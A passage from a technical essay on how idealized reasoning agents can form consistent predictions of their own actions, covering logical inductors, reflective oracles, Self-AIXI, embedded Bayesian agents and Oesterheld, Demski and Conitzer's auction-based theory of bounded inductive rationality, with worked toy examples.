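A contrary agent can still rule out a consistent forecast by reacting abruptly. Suppose it does 1 if *p* is below 1/2 and does 0 otherwise. Then *f* drops from 1 to 0 at *p* = 1/2 and never equals *p*. Blurring the jump solves the problem. If the agent can read its forecast only to within 0.01, with every error in that range equally likely, then *f*(*p*) falls in a straight line from 1 at *p* = 0.49 to 0 at *p* = 0.51, and it equals *p* at 1/2. Logical inductors blur the jump by limiting the precision of the bettors who test a forecast, and reflective oracles blur it by randomizing.

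### Logical inductors

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Every sentence φ of a formal language has a share that is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The price on day *n*, written P*ₙ*(φ), is the reasoner's probability for φ on that day. A slow theorem prover adds each sentence it proves to a public list.

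A trader is a rule that looks at the prices each day and places orders to buy or sell. It is efficiently computable if the time it needs to write out its strategy for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. To value a trader's holdings on a given day, consider every way of assigning truth and falsehood to sentences that does not yet conflict with the published theorems. The trader exploits the market if these values, over all days and all such assignments, have a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, it risks a finite amount and can gain without end. The criterion is then:

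A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem prover publishes the sentence on day 100, the trader has risked at most $50 by then. Its total profit then grows by 50 cents a day without limit, so this market is not a logical inductor. However, a few days of bad prices don't violate the criterion. A logical inductor would still satisfy it if someone set every price to zero on day 23.

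Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can produce such prices for any theorem prover of this kind. Roughly, for any one trader there are prices at which it would not trade. The algorithm combines the traders into one large trader, adding more each day, and sets prices that leave this large trader almost nothing to gain.

The criterion helps with self-prediction. Suppose the survey robot makes a trip every day and always turns back, but proving that it turns back on trip *n* takes a very long calculation. Let φ*ₙ* be the sentence "the robot turns back on trip *n*". Then P*ₙ*(φ*ₙ*) approaches 1 as *n* grows, long before the proofs arrive. Otherwise a trader could buy a share whenever the price was below, say, 95 cents, wait for the proof, collect a dollar and repeat. The inductor learns the pattern without simulating the robot step by step, so the limit on the speed of a complete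 simulation does not apply to it.

### A sentence about its own price

The diagonal lemma gives a sentence χ that is true if and only if its price on day *n* is below 50 cents. An equivalent robot would turn back on trip *n* exactly when the market gave that action a probability below one half. At a price of 40 cents, χ is true, and anyone who buys a share gains 60 cents. At 60 cents, χ is false, and anyone who sells a share keeps the 60 cents. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would satisfy them all.

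The definition of a trader rules out the abrupt switch by requiring orders to change continuously with prices. For example, a trader might buy one share at 49 cents or less and sell one at 51 cents or more. In between, its order has to pass through zero, and if the order changes at a steady rate, it does so at exactly 50 cents. A more aggressive trader could make the whole change within a tenth of a cent, but its order would still pass through zero. The market can therefore settle at a price where the traders included so far neither buy nor sell. As the market includes more precise traders, that price moves closer to 50 cents.

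The general theorem covers any threshold *p* that is a fraction between 0 and 1. If χ*ₙ* says "my price on day *n* is below *p*", then

P*ₙ*(χ*ₙ*) → *p* as *n* → ∞.

For a threshold of 0.8, the price ends up so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell whether it will be just above or just below. Over time, the proportion of true sentences keeps returning to about 80 percent, because otherwise a trader could profit by always buying or always selling. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a person whose friend has a precise brain scanner and asks how likely she is to give this very claim a probability below 80 percent at ten o'clock tomorrow. If she becomes confident that she will, she should become less confident, and vice versa, until her belief is so close to 80 percent that she can't tell whether the scanner will show it above or below.

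Each χ*ₙ* is still either true or false, and anyone who calculates the price exactly can find out which. The robot that acts on the price also remains deterministic. The probability of one half reflects the limits of the market's predictions at that time.

An inductor also learns what its own probabilities are. If the price of φ*ₙ* is inside a range and more than a small margin from its endpoints, the inductor becomes nearly certain that the price is in that range. The margin can shrink to zero as *n* grows. This result does not apply to the paradoxical sentence because its price is always within the margin of its threshold.

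These guarantees are about the long run, so they don't cover any particular trip the robot makes. Garrabrant and colleagues say that the known bounds on how fast the guarantees take hold are poor. They also say that a logical inductor is not a decision-making algorithm. It shows that a reasoner can have stable probabilities about a process that reacts to them, but a planner would still need a way to choose actions using those probabilities.

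### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, give a more general version. The oracle takes questions about programs that can toss coins and can put questions to the same oracle. A query names a program T, an input *x*, a possible output α and a fraction *p*, and it asks whether T outputs α on *x* with probability greater than *p*. Let *q* be that probability. If T always halts, the oracle is reflective when

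- it answers yes if *q* > *p*;
- it answers no if *q* < *p*;
- it may answer at random, with any bias, if *q* = *p*.

Let T be the contrary program. T queries the oracle about whether T itself outputs α with probability greater than 1/2. T outputs β if the answer is yes and α if it is no. Let *r* be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so that *q* = 1 − *r*.

1. If *q* were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer yes. Then *r* would be 1 and *q* would be 0, which is not above 1/2.
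2. If *q* were below 1/2, the oracle would have to answer no. Then *r* would be 0 and *q* would be 1, which is not below 1/2.
3. So *q* is exactly 1/2. The oracle may then answer at random, and since *r* = 1 − *q*, it has to answer yes half the time.

Every reflective oracle therefore answers this query with a fair coin toss. The program's behaviour is random, whereas the robot that watches the market price is deterministic. Each query lets a program halve the range in which a probability could lie, so ten queries locate *q* to within about a thousandth. But the program can never establish that *q* is exactly 1/2, which it would have to do to act against the oracle.

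Programs that may run forever need a further rule. Suppose a program outputs α with probability 0.3, outputs β with probability 0.5, and otherwise never stops. The oracle divides the remaining 0.2 between the two outputs, so it assigns α a probability between 0.3 and 0.5 and β the rest. This gives every program a complete forecast, even if no one can determine whether it halts.

No ordinary program can do all this, so a reflective oracle is not computable. But Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved in 2016 that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of estimates for each answer that approaches the correct value, although it cannot compute how close the estimates are.

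Reflective oracles are also not unique. Suppose a compliant program outputs α if the oracle answers that α is more likely than not, and β otherwise. An oracle that always answers yes to this query is correct, because the program then always outputs α. An oracle that always answers no is also correct, as is one that answers by tossing a fair coin. Consistency therefore permits three different forecasts for this program, and the choice of oracle determines which one is true.

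### Priors that include the agent's own policy

A Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses, gives each a positive weight, and shifts weight towards those that predict well. If a true hypothesis has an initial weight of 1/1,000, the agent gives every sequence of events at least a thousandth of its true probability. This bound makes the agent's predictions converge on the truth along the history it experiences. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer used a condition of this kind, called a grain of truth, to study players who learn to predict each other in a repeated game.

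Wyeth and colleagues describe a small class of policies that satisfies the condition in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each policy cooperates until a given step or until anyone defects, whichever comes first, and defects from then on. If a player believes that its opponent uses one of these policies and will very likely defect at step 50, its best reply may be to defect one step earlier, which is another policy in the class. The players can then predict each other without leaving the class, but every policy in the class follows this same pattern of play.

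Larger classes of hypotheses tend to exclude the agents that reason about them. A Bayesian agent has to weigh every hypothesis in its class to choose well, and *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues) points out that the weighted mixture of a large class can be harder to compute than any of its members. An agent whose class contains only policies simpler than its own gives its own policy no weight.

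A reflective oracle lets an agent avoid this. Wyeth and colleagues consider the class of all policies that a coin-tossing program with access to a fixed reflective oracle can carry out. This class contains every computable policy. It also contains the mixture of the whole class, because a program in the class can query the oracle about every program in the class, including itself. The oracle fills in the missing probabilities of programs that run forever, so a computer can list the class without working out which programs halt. The class then also contains the best policy for an agent that is uncertain which member it faces.

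A 2001 argument by Dean Foster and Peyton Young seems to rule out consistent probabilities about one's own actions. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so each player has to be unpredictable. Foster and Young change the payoffs by small random amounts. A player's two options then almost never have exactly equal value, so a player who maximises has no reason to randomise. But if neither player randomises, they either fail to predict each other or fail to exploit what they predict. Wyeth and colleagues reply that the class they use is too small to allow arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs, and that the oracle can adjust the players' beliefs until the two options are exactly equal. This answers the mathematical objection, but agents with ordinary rounding errors could not rely on such exact ties.

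### Planning with a self-model

Catt and colleagues define Self-AIXI, an agent that uses such a mixture to plan. Its predecessor, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, is an idealised agent that has a mixture over possible environments and, at every step, searches through every course of action it could take in future. Self-AIXI looks only one action ahead and predicts what it will do after that.

It has two mixtures. One, ξ, predicts what the agent will observe and what rewards it will get. The other, ζ, is the self-model. It is a weighted average over policies,

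ζ(*a* | *h*) = Σ ω(π | *h*) π(*a* | *h*),

where the sum runs over the policies π in some class and ω(π | *h*) is the weight of π after history *h*. When the agent takes action *a*, the weight of each policy changes to ω(π | *h*) π(*a* | *h*) / ζ(*a* | *h*), so policies that expected the action gain weight. The agent's rule is

π_S(*h*) = an action *a* that maximises Q(*h*, *a*),

where Q(*h*, *a*) is the expected total of discounted rewards if the agent takes *a* now, ξ predicts its observations and ζ predicts all its later actions. AIXI would instead assume that every later action will also be the best one available.

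The agent's maximisation and its self-model can improve each other. If the maximisation finds an action slightly better than those the self-model predicted, the agent takes it, and the self-model is updated to predict such actions. Later values are based on this better behaviour, so the next maximisation can find even better actions. Catt and colleagues compare this with game-playing programs such as MuZero, which train a network to predict the moves that their own search recommends. They also tested practical approximations of both agents in five environments. The approximation of Self-AIXI did better than that of AIXI in three and equally well in the other two.

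### A wrong self-model that experience never corrects

The survey robot shows how the loop can fail. Suppose the southern route is now worth 7 points. The northern route still leads to the ridge, where turning back is worth 10 and pressing on is worth 0. The robot follows the Self-AIXI rule and counts only the points from the present trip. Two policies remain in its self-model. Both go south from base camp until the robot has been to the ridge. At the ridge, one policy, with weight 0.6, would turn back, and the other, with weight 0.4, would press on.

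1. At base camp, the robot values the northern route at 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The southern route is worth 7, so it goes south.
2. Both policies in the self-model predicted that it would go south. Neither gains weight from being right, so the weights stay at 0.6 and 0.4.
3. On the next trip the robot makes the same calculation and goes south again, and so on forever.

If the robot reached the ridge, its rule would compare 10 with 0, and it would turn back. It loses 3 points on every trip because it underestimates itself. (If it really would press on, predicting so would not be an underestimate.) One visit would correct the error, because the robot would see itself turn back, the first policy's weight would rise to 1, and it would value the northern route at 10 from then on. AIXI would not need the visit, since it assumes from the start that it will choose well at the ridge.

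The robot makes this mistake even though its self-model has a grain of truth, since it gave a weight of 0.6 throughout to the policy that turns back, which is the robot's real policy. The self-model's forecasts were also correct on every trip the robot made. Catt and colleagues prove that a self-model's predictions converge to the truth if it gives the agent's policy positive weight, but their proof covers only histories that the agent itself generates. The value of going north depends on a history that this robot never generates.

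Their theorem that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI therefore needs a condition about unvisited histories, which they call being "sensible off-policy". The condition limits the gap Δ(*h*) between the best value available after history *h* and the value the self-model expects there. On average over the agent's own histories, the largest expected gap after any next action must be at most 1 + α times the expected gap after the action the agent takes, where 1 + α is less than 1/γ and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, the gap off the agent's path can be at most about 11 percent larger than the gap on it. The robot fails this condition because its gap is 10 − 6 = 4 at the ridge and 0 after going south, and no multiple of 0 reaches 4.

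Catt and colleagues assume the condition and conjecture that it holds except in some exotic classes. The robot's class is artificial because it contains only two policies. In a richer class, the robot might see itself take the better option in thousands of other choices and shift its weight towards policies that always do so. It could then expect to turn back without ever having gone north. But a policy that chooses well everywhere except at the ridge fits the same record, so only the initial weights can favour one policy over the other. They might favour the first because the exception makes the second more complicated. This makes the conjecture plausible for an agent that prefers simple policies, but does not prove it.

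The theorem also assumes that Self-AIXI's own policy is in the class that its self-model covers. A designer can't ensure this by adding the policy to the class, because that changes the mixture ζ, and the Self-AIXI policy based on the new mixture may be different. Catt and colleagues left this problem open, and Wyeth and colleagues solved it with a reflective oracle. The class of policies that programs with the oracle can carry out contains both a mixture ζ that gives every member positive weight and a Self-AIXI policy based on that ζ. Wyeth and colleagues prove this for environments without access to the oracle and for environments that share it, which can contain other agents of the same kind.

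Wyeth and colleagues do not address the remaining condition, on unvisited histories, which they call "technical and slightly unnatural". They report that nobody has shown it to hold for any pair of policy and environment classes. Self-AIXI therefore has a consistent self-model, but its convergence to the best behaviour remains conditional on it.

Exploration is an obvious remedy, since one trip north would have been enough. Wyeth and colleagues study a different agent, which explores by Thompson sampling. From time to time it picks an environment at random, in proportion to its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if it were certain of that environment. They show that such agents learn to respond almost optimally to one another, even when they start without knowing the game or the number of other players. But these agents plan their later actions by search, so they do not have to learn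 a self-model. Catt and colleagues list a version of Self-AIXI with Thompson sampling as future work.

### Whether an action is evidence about the agent

Self-AIXI's rule also raises a question about what the agent may infer from the action it is considering. Give the robot a different pair of policies. The first goes north on half of all trips and turns back at the ridge. The second goes north on one trip in ten and presses on. The weights are again 0.6 and 0.4. If the robot uses these weights as they stand, the northern route is worth 6, so it goes south for 7. But going north is more typical of the first policy. If the robot first updates on the supposition that it goes north, that policy's weight becomes

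(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.30 / 0.34 ≈ 0.88,

and the northern route is worth 8.8.

Wyeth and colleagues noticed that one formula in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* leaves out this update, and they think the omission was unintended. They say the omission would make Self-AIXI a kind of one-step causal decision theorist, an agent that judges an action by what the action brings about. With the update, the agent follows evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what the agent would expect if it learned that it had taken that action. The update is reasonable if the robot's choice of route reflects how it behaves at the ridge, but suspect if the robot goes north only because of this calculation, since the calculation doesn't make the robot more careful.

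### Agents that predict the universe they are part of

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) makes this kind of inference central. Its embedded Bayesian agent has a single mixture over universes, each containing the agent, its surroundings and any other agents, whereas Self-AIXI has separate mixtures for its environment and its own policy. The embedded agent predicts its actions and observations together, so what it learns about one can change what it expects of the other.

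The effect is clearest when the agent plays against something like itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that FairBot played, cooperating earns 2 if the other player cooperates and 0 if it defects, while defecting earns 3 or 1 respectively. Suppose the agent assigns a total weight of 0.45 to universes in which both players cooperate, 0.45 to those in which both defect, and 0.05 to each of the two mixed cases. The probability that the other player cooperates is then 0.45/0.50 = 0.9 given that the agent cooperates, and 0.1 given that it defects. Cooperation has an expected value of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and defection has one of 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2, so the agent cooperates.

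An agent with separate beliefs about itself and the other player would give the other player a 0.5 chance of cooperating regardless of its own action, so cooperation would be worth 1 to it and defection 2. More generally, if *s* is the probability that the other player does the same as the agent, cooperation is worth 2*s* and defection 3 − 2*s*, so an evidential agent cooperates only if *s* is above 0.75.

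A causal decision theorist would object that the agent's choice does not affect the other player's, and that defecting earns one point more whatever the other player does. Meulemans and colleagues argue that it is rational for an agent that is part of the world it predicts to reason evidentially, because agents often resemble each other for real reasons. Two AI systems may be copies of the same model, two organisms may share genes, or separate agents may have found the same solution to the same problem. The resemblance certainly helps an agent predict others, but causal and evidential decision theorists have long disagreed about whether it should also guide the agent's choice, and consistent probabilities do not settle that dispute. Levi would reject the calculation at an earlier step, because it divides by the probability the agent assigns to its own action.

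Meulemans and colleagues also argue that an agent that prefers simple explanations will expect such resemblances from the start. Their idealised agent gives a universe less prior weight the longer its shortest description is, and a universe with two copies of one program has a shorter description than one with two unrelated programs. They prove that, under this prior, the agent's policy and its environment always carry some information about each other.

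This does not make the initial connection strong. Suppose the agent's program takes 1,000 bits to describe, and "the other player runs the same program" adds 10 bits. If each extra bit halves the weight, the universe with the copy has 2⁹⁹⁰ times the weight of a universe with any particular unrelated program of 1,000 bits. But there are almost 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such programs, so together they outweigh the copy by about 1,000 to 1. The agent would need a lot of evidence before the possibility of a copy alone raised *s* above 0.75.

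#### Subjective and objective embedded equilibria

An equilibrium is a set of policies that no player has reason to change. Meulemans and colleagues define two kinds for agents with connected beliefs. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response to its beliefs about the universe, including itself and its similarity to others. In an embedded equilibrium, the policies are optimal given the agents' actual similarities. The embedded equilibrium is their counterpart to the Nash equilibrium, in which each player's policy is a best response to the others' policies and similarity plays no part.

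To see the difference, suppose two exact copies of an agent each believe that the other will defect regardless of their own choice. Both defect, get 1 each and see their predictions confirmed in every round. Mutual defection is a subjective embedded equilibrium because, if the belief were true, cooperating would earn 0. But the belief is false, because the copies always act alike. If one cooperated, both would, and each would get 2. On an evidential view, mutual defection is therefore not an objective embedded equilibrium. The copies never discover their mistake because they never cooperate, just as the robot never tests its wrong forecast about going north.

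Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded Bayesian agents converge to approximate subjective embedded equilibria if their beliefs have a grain of truth, meaning that each agent gives positive weight to the universe it is in. That universe contains all the agents, including their beliefs and ways of learning. The result does not require the world to stay the same over time, which is an advantage when several agents are learning at once. But it does not guarantee that the agents will discover how similar they are, or that they will cooperate.

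Meulemans and colleagues again use reflective oracles to satisfy the grain of truth condition with a class that includes every computable universe. Their agents are therefore uncomputable, and their consistent predictions of each other depend on a shared oracle. Wyeth and colleagues also assume a shared oracle for their results with several players. They call this assumption critical but find it hard to see what could justify it. They find it more reasonable for a single agent that predicts itself, because that agent can use one oracle for its policy and its environment, and the environment does not have to use an oracle at all. They suggest more tentatively that members of one culture, or parts of one mind, might share something like an oracle.

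The compliant program does what its oracle predicts, but the prediction can still be wrong if players use different oracles. Suppose two players run this program, and each wants to make the same choice as the other. One player's oracle says that both will choose α, and the other's says that both will choose β. Each player follows its own oracle, so they choose differently and both forecasts are wrong. Each forecast would have come true if both players had used the oracle that gave it.

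## The view that recommendations should be judged by whether they deliver the reward they promise

Self-AIXI and the embedded Bayesian agents choose by predicting themselves, and their guarantees depend on an oracle that no ordinary program can reproduce. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes a rule that an ordinary program can use to choose without predicting its own action. The agent considers recommendations that each come with a promised reward, and over time it follows the ones that deliver that reward.

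In this setting, an agent faces a sequence of decisions. In each round, it chooses one option from a finite set and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It sees only that reward, and the theory does not assume there is any fact about the rewards the other options would have given.

### The simplified adversarial offer

One decision problem shows why such facts cause trouble. A safe option gives a reward of 1/2. A contrary option gives a reward of 1 if the agent's program, when run on this same problem, chooses the safe option, and 0 if it chooses the contrary option.

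Imagine a deterministic agent that knows every logical consequence of what it knows and always takes the option that is worth more.

1. The agent knows which option its program chooses, because that follows from the code.
2. If the program chooses the safe option, the contrary option is worth 1. That is more than 1/2, so the agent takes the contrary option.
3. If the program chooses the contrary option, that option is worth 0. That is less than 1/2, so the agent takes the safe option.

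Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no such agent can exist. This is worse than the five-and-ten problem, where the agent's beliefs were consistent, although one of them was useless for choosing.

A deterministic program gets 1/2 if it takes the safe option and 0 if it takes the contrary option. No deterministic program can get the reward of 1, because the contrary option is worth 1 only if the program doesn't take it.

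The problem simplifies one from *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021), which argued that causal decision theorists will sometimes lose money voluntarily. Oesterheld and colleagues call the simplified offer extreme and unrealistic, but they point out that games between agents who reason about each other have the same elements, since one player may gain by proving the other's prediction wrong.

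### Promises, tests and records

In this theory, a hypothesis is a rule that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward for taking it. The agent also estimates the reward it will get. In round *t*, *e*ₜ is the agent's estimate, *r*ₜ is the reward it receives and *p*ₜ is the reward a particular hypothesis promises.

The agent must not overestimate its rewards on average. Its cumulative overestimation after T rounds is

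L(T) = Σ (*e*ₜ − *r*ₜ), summed over rounds 1 to T,

and in the long run L(T)/T must not stay above zero by any fixed amount.

The agent must also have grounds for turning down higher promises. It rejects a hypothesis in any round where *p*ₜ is greater than *e*ₜ. It tests a hypothesis by taking the option that the hypothesis recommends, though not every round in which it takes that option has to count as a test. The record of the hypothesis is

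R(T) = Σ (*r*ₜ − *p*ₜ), summed over the test rounds up to T.

The agent must eventually stop rejecting a hypothesis unless the hypothesis's record, measured at the rounds when the agent rejects it, falls towards minus infinity.

For example, if a hypothesis promises a reward of 0.8 and the option it recommends yields 0.5, each test lowers the hypothesis's record by 0.3. After 100 tests the record is −30. The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis, but it must also keep testing it, because the record has to keep falling.

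Either requirement would be easy to meet alone. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates its reward, and one that always estimates 1 has no hypotheses to test because none can promise more. Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent that meets both requirements for every hypothesis in some class a boundedly rational inductive agent for that class. The class could contain, for example, every program of up to eight megabytes, or every program that runs within a certain time.

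Without the promises, an agent could try each hypothesis now and then and follow the one with the highest average reward, but that comparison is fair only if the hypotheses face similar rounds. Suppose that poor rounds offer 0.2 or 0.4, and rich rounds offer 0.6 or 0.9. One hypothesis always recommends the largest number. A rival recommends the smallest number above 0.5, or the largest number if none is above 0.5. If the agent tries the first hypothesis only in poor rounds and the rival only in rich ones, their averages are 0.4 and 0.6, even though the rival never does better in the same round.

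When hypotheses promise rewards, the better one can promise 0.4 in poor rounds and 0.9 in rich ones. Its record is then 0 whichever rounds the agent uses for tests, so the agent cannot keep rejecting it. Random testing would also remove the bias, but only if the agent had a source of randomness independent of its rewards, which Oesterheld and colleagues did not want to assume.

### Betting on remote digits of pi

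Suppose an agent must choose between one option that pays the 10¹⁰⁰-th binary digit of pi, which is either 0 or 1, and another that pays 0.6. Under standard Bayesian decision theory, the agent should calculate the digit and choose the first option if the digit is 1. The agent almost certainly can't do that calculation. If it can do no better than guess, the first option is worth 0.5 to it, and it should take the 0.6.

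Oesterheld and colleagues claim only that an agent must learn to get bets like this right, not that it must get any single one right. Suppose that in round *t* the agent chooses between a reward equal to the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of pi and a known payment *x*ₜ. Assume also that the agent cannot predict these digits better than chance, which seems to be true but is unproved.

1. One hypothesis recommends the sure payment and promises *x*ₜ. It keeps its promise exactly, so its record is always 0. The agent can therefore reject it only finitely often, and from some round on *e*ₜ is at least *x*ₜ.
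2. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. Its tests pay 0.5 on average, so its record rises by about 0.01 per test. The agent must eventually stop rejecting it too, and *e*ₜ is then at least 0.49. The same holds for promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on.
3. In the limit, then, the agent's estimate is at least 1/2 and at least *x*ₜ. Because it must not overestimate on average, it also has to earn that much on average.
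4. If it cannot guess the digits, it can earn that much only by taking the digit when *x*ₜ is below 1/2 and the payment when *x*ₜ is above 1/2, in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

If *x*ₜ alternates between 0.3 and 0.7, an agent that always takes the payment earns 0.5 on average, and so does one that always takes the digit. The policy in step 4 earns 0.6. The argument doesn't use a probability for the agent's own choice, so Levi and Spohn could accept it.

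### The adversarial offer again

The same reasoning applies to the adversarial offer when it is repeated every round. A hypothesis that recommends the safe option and promises 1/2 always has a record of 0. The agent's estimate must therefore be at least 1/2 in all but finitely many rounds, and its average reward must be at least 1/2 in the long run. Since the contrary option gives a reward of 0 whenever the agent takes it, the agent must take the safe option in all but a vanishing share of rounds. A hypothesis that recommends the contrary option and promises 1 loses 1 from its record at every test.

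A critic could complain that the agent keeps passing up a reward of 1, because the contrary option is worth 1 in each round where the agent takes the safe one. Much research on learning uses a standard of this kind, called regret, which is how much better the agent would have done by always following some fixed recommendation if every option's payoff had stayed the same. On the adversarial offer, every deterministic agent has an average regret of at least 1/4 per round in the long run. An agent can reduce its regret by tossing coins that the environment cannot predict.

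Oesterheld and colleagues think it odd for a theory of rational choice to require such coins. They also give an example in which an agent loses most of its reward by minimising regret. Let *q* be the probability that the agent takes option 1. Option 1 gives a reward of 1/4 + *q*/2, and option 2 gives *q*/4 more. An agent that always takes option 1 gets 3/4, with a regret of 1/4 because option 2 would have given 1. An agent that always takes option 2 gets 1/4 and has no regret, because option 1 would have given the same.

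A boundedly rational inductive agent that does not randomise learns to take option 1, because following a hypothesis that recommends it and promises a reward of 3/4 delivers that reward. Oesterheld and colleagues say that their agents generally side with evidential decision theory in problems where the environment predicts the agent. The example will therefore not convince a causal decision theorist, who would favour option 2.

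### An auction that meets both requirements

A program can meet the two requirements by holding an auction among hypotheses in every round:

1. Each hypothesis has an account, which starts at zero and receives a small allowance in each round.
2. Each hypothesis bids its promise, or the whole of its account if that is less.
3. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends, and uses the winning bid as its own estimate.
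4. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.

A hypothesis loses money only when it wins the bidding and then delivers less reward than it promised. If it keeps promising too much, it eventually can't bid high. The allowance lets a hypothesis that has lost all its money bid again later, in case its losses were bad luck.

The total allowance for each hypothesis must grow without limit, but the average amount given out per round must shrink to zero. The second condition prevents the agent from overestimating in the long run, because accounts never go below zero and any excess of bids over rewards must come from the allowances.

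In one schedule that Oesterheld and colleagues give, the *i*-th hypothesis on a list receives an allowance of 1/(*ni*²) in round *n*. The allowances in the first 1,000 rounds add up to at most 12.3, so the agent's estimates exceed its rewards by at most about 0.012 per round on average. But hypotheses further down the list may take a very long time to win. If the top hypothesis keeps winning by promising and delivering 0.4, a tenth hypothesis that could deliver 0.5 cannot win until its account exceeds 0.4, which takes more than 10¹⁷ rounds.

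A more generous schedule, with √*n* in place of *n*, cuts the wait to about 430 rounds but raises the limit on the average overestimate after 1,000 rounds to about 0.10. Oesterheld described this trade-off in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan. An agent that quickly tests every hypothesis finds good ones sooner but spends more rounds following bad ones.

The auction itself needs little computation. If each hypothesis gets time proportional to *g*(*t*) in round *t*, the agent needs time *g*(*t*) multiplied by a factor that can grow as slowly as the designer likes. The program starts with a few hypotheses and gradually adds others. It only has to find the highest bid, whereas a logical inductor has to find a set of prices at which its traders are in balance.

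The agent cannot be as fast as the hypotheses, however. If it were as fast, one hypothesis could run the agent's program, recommend an option that the agent does not choose, and promise a reward of 1. The agent would reject this hypothesis whenever its own estimate was below 1, and could never test it. This is another diagonal argument, but it does not rule out the auction, because the auction takes more time than any of its hypotheses may use.

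### Guaranteed payoffs, lotteries and games

Oesterheld and colleagues prove several general results for agents that cover all hypotheses computable within a given time limit. Suppose that in every round a fast program can identify an option that gives a reward of at least some known amount whenever the agent takes it. The agent's long-run average reward is then at least the average of those amounts. For example, if an agent can always take a guaranteed sum instead of betting, nobody can keep its average reward below that sum forever by offering it bad bets.

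This result also applies to the five-and-ten problem if the agent faces it repeatedly. With the payoffs divided by ten, the bills pay 0.5 and 1. Suppose an agent always takes the five and estimates its reward at 0.5. In every round, it then rejects the hypothesis that recommends the ten and promises 1. The agent has to test that hypothesis, even if it has a spurious proof that the ten pays nothing. The tests pay 1, so the agent cannot keep taking the five.

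Similar results hold for lotteries. If an option's rewards are independent random draws whose means a fast program can calculate, the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average of those means. The same is true of rewards that are not random, as long as no program within the relevant time limit can pick out rounds in advance in which the average reward differs from the average of the stated means. Agents therefore learn to value an unpredictable but deterministic sequence as they would value a lottery. The remote digits of pi seem to be such a sequence.

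The results for games are less definite. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that FairBot played, each player can guarantee itself a payoff of 1 by defecting, and mutual cooperation gives each 2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any pattern of joint play that gives both players more than they can guarantee themselves, some pair of boundedly rational inductive agents will settle as close to that pattern as one likes. So two such agents can learn to cooperate almost always, even though each cares only about the present round. Conversely, an agent that covers at least the simplest hypotheses never gets less in the long run than it can guarantee itself.

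The proof uses a contrived pair of agents. Both cooperate in most rounds and always estimate a reward of, say, 1.5. In the remaining rounds, which they jointly pick at random, one agent tests an option while the other makes the move that is worst for the tester. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 3 gets only 1 in its tests. A hypothesis that recommends cooperating and promises 2 gets 0, although cooperating yields 2 in ordinary rounds. Both records fall without limit, so the agents may reject both hypotheses forever. The requirements permit this because they let the agent decide which rounds count as tests. So the theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but not that it is likely.

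Oesterheld told Filan that an agent playing an exact copy of itself would learn to cooperate, since the copy defects whenever the agent does. But a hypothesis could make the two act differently by basing its recommendation on something the other agent's hypotheses do not share, such as a random number. In his experiments, which used fairly simple hypotheses, the agents generally learned to defect. He was unsure whether cooperation would arise without careful adjustment of the two auctions.

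### What the guarantees leave out

All these guarantees concern the long run. An agent could take the contrary option in each of its first million rounds and still meet both requirements. The tests also never stop, because an agent that keeps rejecting a hypothesis has to follow that hypothesis's recommendations infinitely often, though in a shrinking share of rounds. One such test could strand the survey robot for good, but the theory assumes that there is always another round.

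Leaving the rewards of untaken options undefined avoids the contradiction in the adversarial offer, but then the theory provides no way to judge whether the agent made a mistake in a particular round. It only measures how promises turned out over many tests. Those tests may also be misleading. If a troll blows up the bridge whenever an agent crosses as a test, every hypothesis that recommends crossing and promises a good reward will fail. An agent that almost always stays put then meets the theory's requirements, even if crossing would have been safe when it was not a test.

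Whether an agent counts as rational also depends on the class of hypotheses. If every hypothesis in the class recommends the southern route, a robot that never goes north can count as rational. A larger class makes the standard more demanding, but gives the agent more hypotheses to test before its behavior stabilizes.

The restriction to immediate rewards matters most for planning. In an example Oesterheld gave Filan, an agent that meets the requirements still learns to take a blue box that gives a high reward now, even though taking it lowers the rewards of the next 1,000 rounds.

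### Extending the rule to plans with several steps

The simplest extension treats a whole plan as one option. At base camp, the robot could choose to go south, to go north and then turn back, or to go north and then press on. The rewards, with points divided by ten, are 0.6, 1 and 0 respectively. One hypothesis recommends going north and then turning back, and promises a reward of 1. That reward is always delivered when the robot follows the plan, so over many trips the robot learns to follow this hypothesis. But this works only if the robot can lock its steering at base camp, so that it does not choose again at the ridge.

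Oesterheld suggested to Filan another approach, which he had not analysed in detail. Each hypothesis would promise the total of all future rewards, with later rewards counting for less, and the agent would pay the winner of each auction gradually as the rewards came in. But a different hypothesis might win the next auction. Suppose a plan has 100 steps and yields a reward of 1 only if the agent carries out all of them. If there is a 1 percent chance at each of the 99 later steps that another hypothesis wins and ruins the plan, the plan succeeds with probability 0.99⁹⁹, or about 0.37. A hypothesis recommending the plan can promise only about 0.37 without overstating the reward. It has to forecast what the agent will do at later steps, so the extended rule needs self-prediction after all.

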